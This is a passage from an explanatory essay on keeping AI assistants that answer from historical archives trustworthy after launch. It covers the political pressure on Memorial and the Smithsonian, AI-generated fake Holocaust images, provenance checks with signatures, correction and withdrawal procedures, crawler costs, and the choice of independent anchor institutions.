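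A stricter threshold might make the system decline 95 of the unanswerable questions instead of 80, but also 45 of the 300 that it could have answered. The archive would avoid 15 bad answers with about 60 unsupported claims, but lose 45 answers with about 180 claims, of which about 167 would be supported. That is worthwhile for a question about who betrayed a family, because a false name could harm people who are still alive, but for a question about what prisoners ate, it would be better to keep the lower threshold and show the reader the passages.

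## Keeping the collection trustworthy after launch

An archive's assistant can pass all these tests before launch and still get worse afterwards. The company behind the model may replace it, or forged material may get into the collection. A government may also press the archive to change its account or shut down, and a system that relies on one institution is affected by whatever happens to that institution.

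### The closure of Memorial

Memorial, which Soviet dissidents and historians founded in the late 1980s, compiled a database of about three million victims of political repression in the USSR. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ordered Memorial to close for failing to label its publications as the work of a "foreign agent". A prosecutor also accused it of falsely portraying the Soviet Union as a terrorist state.

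The pressure continued after the closure. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that on 9 April 2026 the Supreme Court banned the "International Public Movement Memorial" as extremist, in a single closed hearing without Memorial's lawyers. On 4 June officials added 36 organisations to the federal extremist list, including regional groups that research history and groups outside Russia that use the Memorial name. People in Russia now risk up to 12 years in prison for financing such an organisation and up to four years for repeatedly displaying its symbols.

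Memorial operates from exile, according to The Moscow Times' *‘Our Work Is About Every Human Life’* (2026), but Russian prosecutors can still charge its people. Amnesty International USA's *Russia* (2026) describes extremism charges against Anna Karetnikova, an advocate who has left the country, over her work for Memorial.

If a Russian museum had built an assistant on Memorial's database, it would have had to switch the assistant off, because a licence fee could count as financing and a logo beside a citation could count as displaying a symbol. A foreign developer wouldn't face those penalties, but if its assistant sent queries to a server in Moscow, it would lose the source when the archive shut down. The custodian can prepare for this by leaving an encrypted copy with an institution in another country and agreeing in advance on when that institution may open it. For confidential interviews,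 the copy is a risk because a foreign court could demand it.

A takeover is harder to notice than a closure. In 2014 the regional government took control of the museum at Perm-36, a former Soviet labour camp, and replaced its founders' management. Critics complained that the new exhibitions portrayed the guards more favourably, but a search program would have found the same museum name before and after. Radio Svoboda reports that Perm-36 is also on the June list. The listing presumably refers to the founders' organisation, since the region still runs the museum.

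### The review of the Smithsonian

The Smithsonian Institution runs 21 national museums in the United States. It receives federal money, but a 17-member Board of Regents governs it. The board includes the chief justice, the vice president, members of Congress and private citizens (Kroll, 2026, *Democrats Vow to Shield Smithsonian From Any Trump Overhaul*).

In August 2025 the White House began a review of eight Smithsonian museums. Its *Letter to the Smithsonian* (2025) gives the aims as celebrating American exceptionalism, removing "divisive or partisan narratives" and restoring confidence in shared institutions before the country's 250th anniversary. It also promises not to interfere with curators' daily work. The review covers websites, teaching materials and digital content, which an AI system would index, and the White House told the museums to start making "content corrections" within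 120 days. In a second letter in December, it complained that most of the documents it had requested were missing. It added that the Smithsonian could use its federal funds only in ways consistent with those requests and with the president's executive order on American history.

On 4 July 2026 the White House Domestic Policy Council published a 162-page report on the National Museum of American History. Its central charge, quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that the Smithsonian under its current leadership "cannot be trusted to tell America's story honestly". The council wants the museum to include more about the founders and the positive role of Christianity, and objects to how it presents slavery, women and immigrants.

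Much of this is a dispute about emphasis, and an elected government can reasonably have opinions about museums that taxpayers fund. But some of the complaints are factual claims that anyone can check. The council wrote that 75% of the advertising boards around the museum promoted exhibits on peoples and traditions "foreign to the United States". Stoilas (2026), in *White, patriarchal and Christian*, found from a footnote that the exhibits were about Mexican American lowrider culture and Filipino Americans.

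ABC News' *Outgoing Secretary Lonnie Bunch affirms Smithsonian's commitment to telling 'full' American story* (2026) reports that Bunch, who heads the Smithsonian, told staff the report was "not a fair characterization". In September the Interior Department threatened to end federal agencies' cooperation on exhibits. Bunch announced his retirement that month and leaves in December. *Spotted on the D.C. Metro* (MacGillis and Kroll, 2026) reports that in late October a commuter on a Washington train photographed a White House staffer's laptop showing a 25-item plan for the American history museum, which included firing its director.

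The plan is a draft and may never take effect. Chellie Pingree, the Democrat due to lead the House subcommittee that controls the Smithsonian's funding, told Kroll that she will investigate. Democrats on the House Administration Committee argue in *The White House Campaign to Seize Control of the Smithsonian* that the institution answers to its regents and to Congress rather than to the president.

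Memorial's supporters in Russia risk prison, while the Smithsonian is open and has powerful defenders. But an AI system may handle the pressure on the Smithsonian worse, because the source stays online and only some of its wording changes. *Trump orders warnings signs be put in front of Smithsonian* (Hallas, 2026) covers the president's order for signs directing visitors to the July report, and notes that the National Portrait Gallery removed a mention of Trump's two impeachments from a plaque. If a system reread the gallery's text every night, its answers could stop mentioning the impeachments by the next morning. A test for unsupported claims would miss the omission, because everything left on the plaque could still be true.

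Such changes also spread through schools. More than four in five American high school history teachers use materials from federal institutions, according to a survey that Schwartz (2026) cites. A revised account could therefore appear on hundreds of school websites, and the copies could look like independent confirmation.

Museums also have good reasons to rewrite their texts, such as new research. Software can compare each new version of a page with the old one and hold back the changes until a curator reviews them. The curator should ask the museum what new evidence led to the change. If the museum offers none, the system can keep both versions and give their dates.

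### Invented photographs and doubtful editions

Forged material threatens even an archive that nobody is pressuring. Spammers on Facebook post AI-made pictures of concentration camps to attract clicks. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers found fake portraits of real Australian survivors next to life stories full of errors.

Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, analysed 100 such posts from the summer of 2026 for the foundation that runs the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg. The platform had labelled only 34% of the posts, and 16% of the videos, as AI-generated. Possin looked mainly for posts about Neuengamme, so these rates may not hold for other subjects. Most of the posts told hopeful stories of liberation and solidarity, a tendency Presner's group also found in chatbots' writing. They also copied the memorials' methods, such as following one person's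 fate and adding a long historical text. Those texts would match a user's question well, so a search program that admitted them would often retrieve them.

In January 2026 a group of memorials and archives, including Buchenwald, Bergen-Belsen and the Arolsen Archives, published an open letter about these images. According to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*, they demand that platforms act against the fakes, label AI-generated content and stop paying the accounts that post it.

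Some synthetic pictures come from respected institutions. The World Jewish Congress released an AI-generated video of Anne Frank to make people pause while scrolling, according to All Israel News' *AI-generated Holocaust content sparks debate among experts*. Yves Kugelmann of the Anne Frank Fonds replied that in ten years nobody would know which footage was real. Jana Keck, writing in Lee and colleagues, describes projects that generated childhood pictures of survivors from photographs of them as adults, and says exhibitions seldom label such images clearly. A system that admits everything on a memorial's website will admit these images too. A book isn't trustworthy just because a reputable institution hosts it, since a university's repository could hold the neo-Nazi edition that ChatGPT recommended to Waddington.

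An archive therefore needs rules for what enters the index:

- Admit items one at a time, never a whole website.
- Require a record of where the original is and who has held it. A post on social media isn't enough.
- Keep out AI-generated pictures and stories, including the archive's own. Machine transcriptions and translations may enter with a label.
- Record the editor, publisher and preface of every edition, and attach a warning to each passage of a denialist one.

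Strict rules will also shut out genuine material. An album that a family finds in an attic may have no paperwork. The archive can keep it in a holding area outside the index until a specialist has examined the paper, the handwriting and the family's account.

The fakes also give people an excuse to reject real evidence. LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* warns that political actors may dismiss authentic documents as AI fabrications, and calls this the greater risk. The tactic is older than AI fakes. In 2010 Viktor Ilyukhin, a communist member of the Russian parliament, claimed that the Politburo's order for the Katyn shootings was a forgery.

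### What a digital signature can prove

Three students at LMU Munich founded the Global Authentic Memory Initiative in November 2025 to help archives answer such accusations. Its system combines a digital fingerprint, a timestamp and an institution's signature, and the initiative has run pilots with the Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials. The German government is contributing 100,000 euros and Google's charitable arm 300,000. Hesse (2026), in *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen*, describes the design as open and independent of any vendor. This matters because archives must be able to check their files long after a supplier has gone out of business.

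Systems of this type generally work as follows:

1. Software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, from the scan of a document. With the common SHA-256 method it is a string of 64 characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
2. The archive signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from the archive.
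3. An outside service adds the date and time.

A reader who later gets the scan from somewhere else can calculate its hash again and compare.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the archive registered | Whether a cropped or compressed copy is genuine, since its hash will differ |
| Signature | Which institution vouched for the file | Whether that institution was free to refuse |
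| Timestamp | The file existed by that date | That the document in the scan is as old as it appears |
| Provenance record | Where the original came from and who has held it | Whether its contents are true |

Burdenko's report on Katyn would pass all four checks even though its main conclusion is a lie, because it is an authentic Soviet document with a well-known history. Signatures help detect forgery and tampering, but they don't show whether a document's claims are true, so the archive still needs a historian's note on what the document can prove.

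Timestamps and hashes can help expose tampering if someone takes over the museum that holds the collection. A new director could sign an altered transcript with the museum's own key, but couldn't give it a timestamp from before the takeover. If institutions in other countries hold copies of the original hashes, and somebody has kept the original file, a researcher can prove that the text changed. The archive should sign the transcript as well as the scan, because a chatbot answers from the transcript.

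### A routine for maintenance

One named curator should be responsible for the index and able to withdraw a passage on the day a problem appears. Every change should create a new dated version, and every answer should show which version it came from. The archive can reconstruct old versions from a log of the changes, so it doesn't have to store a full copy of the collection for each one.

The archive should also specify the exact version of the model it uses, because the supplier may otherwise replace it without warning. Staff will still have to change models eventually, because suppliers retire old ones. If they replace the embedding model, they have to convert the entire collection again, because the lists of numbers produced by two different models can't be compared.

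After each change, staff should repeat the pre-launch test and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old model answered 270 of 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 252, with 12 right that the old one got wrong and 30 wrong that the old one got right. If the two models were equally good, those 42 questions would split roughly 21 to 21, with a standard deviation of √42 ÷ 2 = 3.2. Thirty is 2.8 standard deviations above 21, so the new model is almost certainly worse on this collection.

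If a new model corrects 30 answers but gets 30 others wrong that were right before, the score stays the same. Someone should still read the new errors, because they might all concern the same village.

### Following one correction

The letter that the survivor's mother wrote in the ghetto in 1942 provides an invented example. A reviewer has approved the machine transcription, and the assistant answers:

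> In 1942 the girl's mother wrote that the Nowicki family was hiding her daughter.

On 3 March a woman writes to the archive to say that the people named were her grandparents and that their name should be Nowacki. In Yiddish, the recorded name differs from Nowacki by one letter.

1. The same day, the curator stops the assistant from using the passage. The answer's version number and link show which passage it was.
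2. Two people who read Yiddish examine the photograph of the letter separately. Both find the letter faint but think Nowacki more likely.
3. The woman has a personal interest in the result, so the curator looks for other evidence. In the 1995 interview the survivor clearly says "Nowacki", and a 1942 register puts a family of that name in the village.
4. The curator corrects the transcription and the translation, keeps the old reading in the record, and writes down the reasons.
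5. A search finds "Nowicki" in four other passages. Two repeat the mistake. The other two concern a different family, so replacing the name everywhere would have created new errors.
6. The software makes new embeddings for the three corrected passages. Staff ask the original question in several wordings, and also ask about the real Nowickis.
7. On 21 March the new version goes live. The curator replies to the woman and sends the correction to every partner that holds a copy.

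The assistant now answers:

> In 1942 the girl's mother wrote that a family was hiding her daughter. The surname in the letter is faint but probably reads "Nowacki", the name her daughter gave in a 1995 interview. Versions before 21 March gave it as "Nowicki".

The question is then added to the permanent test, so a later model can't repeat the mistake unnoticed. The archive can't correct a general chatbot that learned the wrong name in training.

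Some reports will be dishonest. A perpetrator's family may want his name off a list, and deniers may send hundreds of complaints about one exhibit. The curator has to judge each report on the evidence and should record refusals as well as corrections.

### When a witness withdraws

If a witness withdraws her consent, and the law or her agreement with the archive allows it, staff have to remove the recording and everything made from it, including the transcript, translation, summaries, embeddings and stored answers. They also have to remove copies at partner institutions and any of this material in older versions of the index.

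When a witness asks an archive to remove her testimony, the archive should leave a marker in its place with the date and the general reason, such as "removed at the witness's request". But a museum under political pressure could use the same words to hide a document that embarrassed the government. An institution in another country could guard against this by checking the request in confidence and countersigning the marker. It wouldn't need to publish the witness's name or keep her testimony.

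### Visits, crawlers and staff time

This work needs money, and many custodians are losing the visits that help them justify their budgets. Lee and colleagues cite a report in which almost 80 percent of arts and cultural organisations had fewer visits from ordinary web searches in the first half of 2025. The figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show how many visits they lost. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's extra visitors from ChatGPT may make up for some of its losses, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check.

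AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, add costs without bringing in readers. People mostly read popular pages, which a server can keep ready, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which the server has to fetch from the main database.

If ten crawlers each copy an archive's catalogue of two million pages once a month, they make about 667,000 requests a day. An archive whose human visitors open 50,000 pages a day would then get more than 13 times as many requests from crawlers as from people. It can block the crawlers, but then chatbots may stop citing it. Offering a downloadable copy of the open part of the catalogue would cost less, provided the companies running the crawlers use it.

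Staff time is scarce too. Since January 2026 the ICRC has accepted requests to trace people from the Second World War and some earlier conflicts only once a year, and it has stopped giving personal help with its First World War website. It made these changes because of a huge digitisation project, which includes 36 million index cards, not because it lost visitors to chatbots. The ICRC expects to open a single online platform by the end of 2027, where many families will be able to search for themselves. Until then, the people who could best investigate an error in an AI answer are busy preparing the records.

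Funders like to pay for new projects, but an archive has to pay a curator every year. An archive that can't afford a curator should offer a search tool without generated answers. Readers then see the documents themselves, and no generated answer repeats the catalogue's errors.

### One anchor or several

A system that takes its facts from a single authoritative institution can repeat that institution's errors, although it is cheaper to run, gives consistent answers and makes clear who is responsible for a mistake. Auschwitz's own museum couldn't publish the right death toll before 1990, and a system that relied on it alone would have repeated the wrong figure of four million.

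Using several institutions as anchors makes it much less likely that all of them fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of losing its independence within ten years, and the causes are unrelated. With three institutions, the chance that all of them lose it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so a system with three anchors will have to deal with a compromised institution more often than a system with a single anchor.

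The causes are unrelated only if the institutions have different governments, funders and owners. Russia put 36 organisations on its list in one day. Three American museums that depend on the same federal budget would offer less protection than one museum each in the United States, Poland and Israel, although governments in all three countries have strong views about the past. An archive run by a community, such as Densho for Japanese Americans, adds a kind of independence that another national museum can't.

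Their evidence also has to be independent. According to the Flossenbürg Concentration Camp Memorial's *Memorial Archives*, more than 30 institutions worked together on a database of concentration camp prisoners. The database includes knowledge that no single memorial had, but it counts as one source, so a name appearing in it doesn't have 30 confirmations.

The anchors should be chosen by a panel of historians and archivists from several countries and members of the communities concerned, including any that the audit found missing from the collection. Professional associations could nominate the members for fixed terms. An AI company shouldn't make the choice, because it has a commercial reason to avoid controversy, and neither should a government, which may be a party to the history. The panel should publish its reasons and regularly review whether each anchor institution shows its evidence,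 corrects its mistakes publicly and can contradict its own government. It shouldn't reserve a place among the anchors for every country, because that would admit state bodies whose task is to deny a crime.

When anchors disagree, the curator should first check whether they are answering the same question. One museum may count everyone deported to a camp and another only those who died there. If the question is the same, the curator should trace each answer back to its evidence. The curator shouldn't simply go with the majority, because for decades most publications gave the wrong death toll for Auschwitz. If informed scholars still disagree after examining the evidence, the system should treat the question as disputed history. If an institution reverses its position without new evidence, the system should keep the earlier version and stop accepting that institution's updates on the subject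 until the panel reviews them.

The Russian Military Historical Society and Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, for instance, now contradict each other about Katyn. The Politburo's order and Shelepin's note prove that the NKVD shot the prisoners, so the system should say so. If a user asks about the 2026 exhibition, the system can describe the society's claim of German involvement and explain why the documents contradict it.
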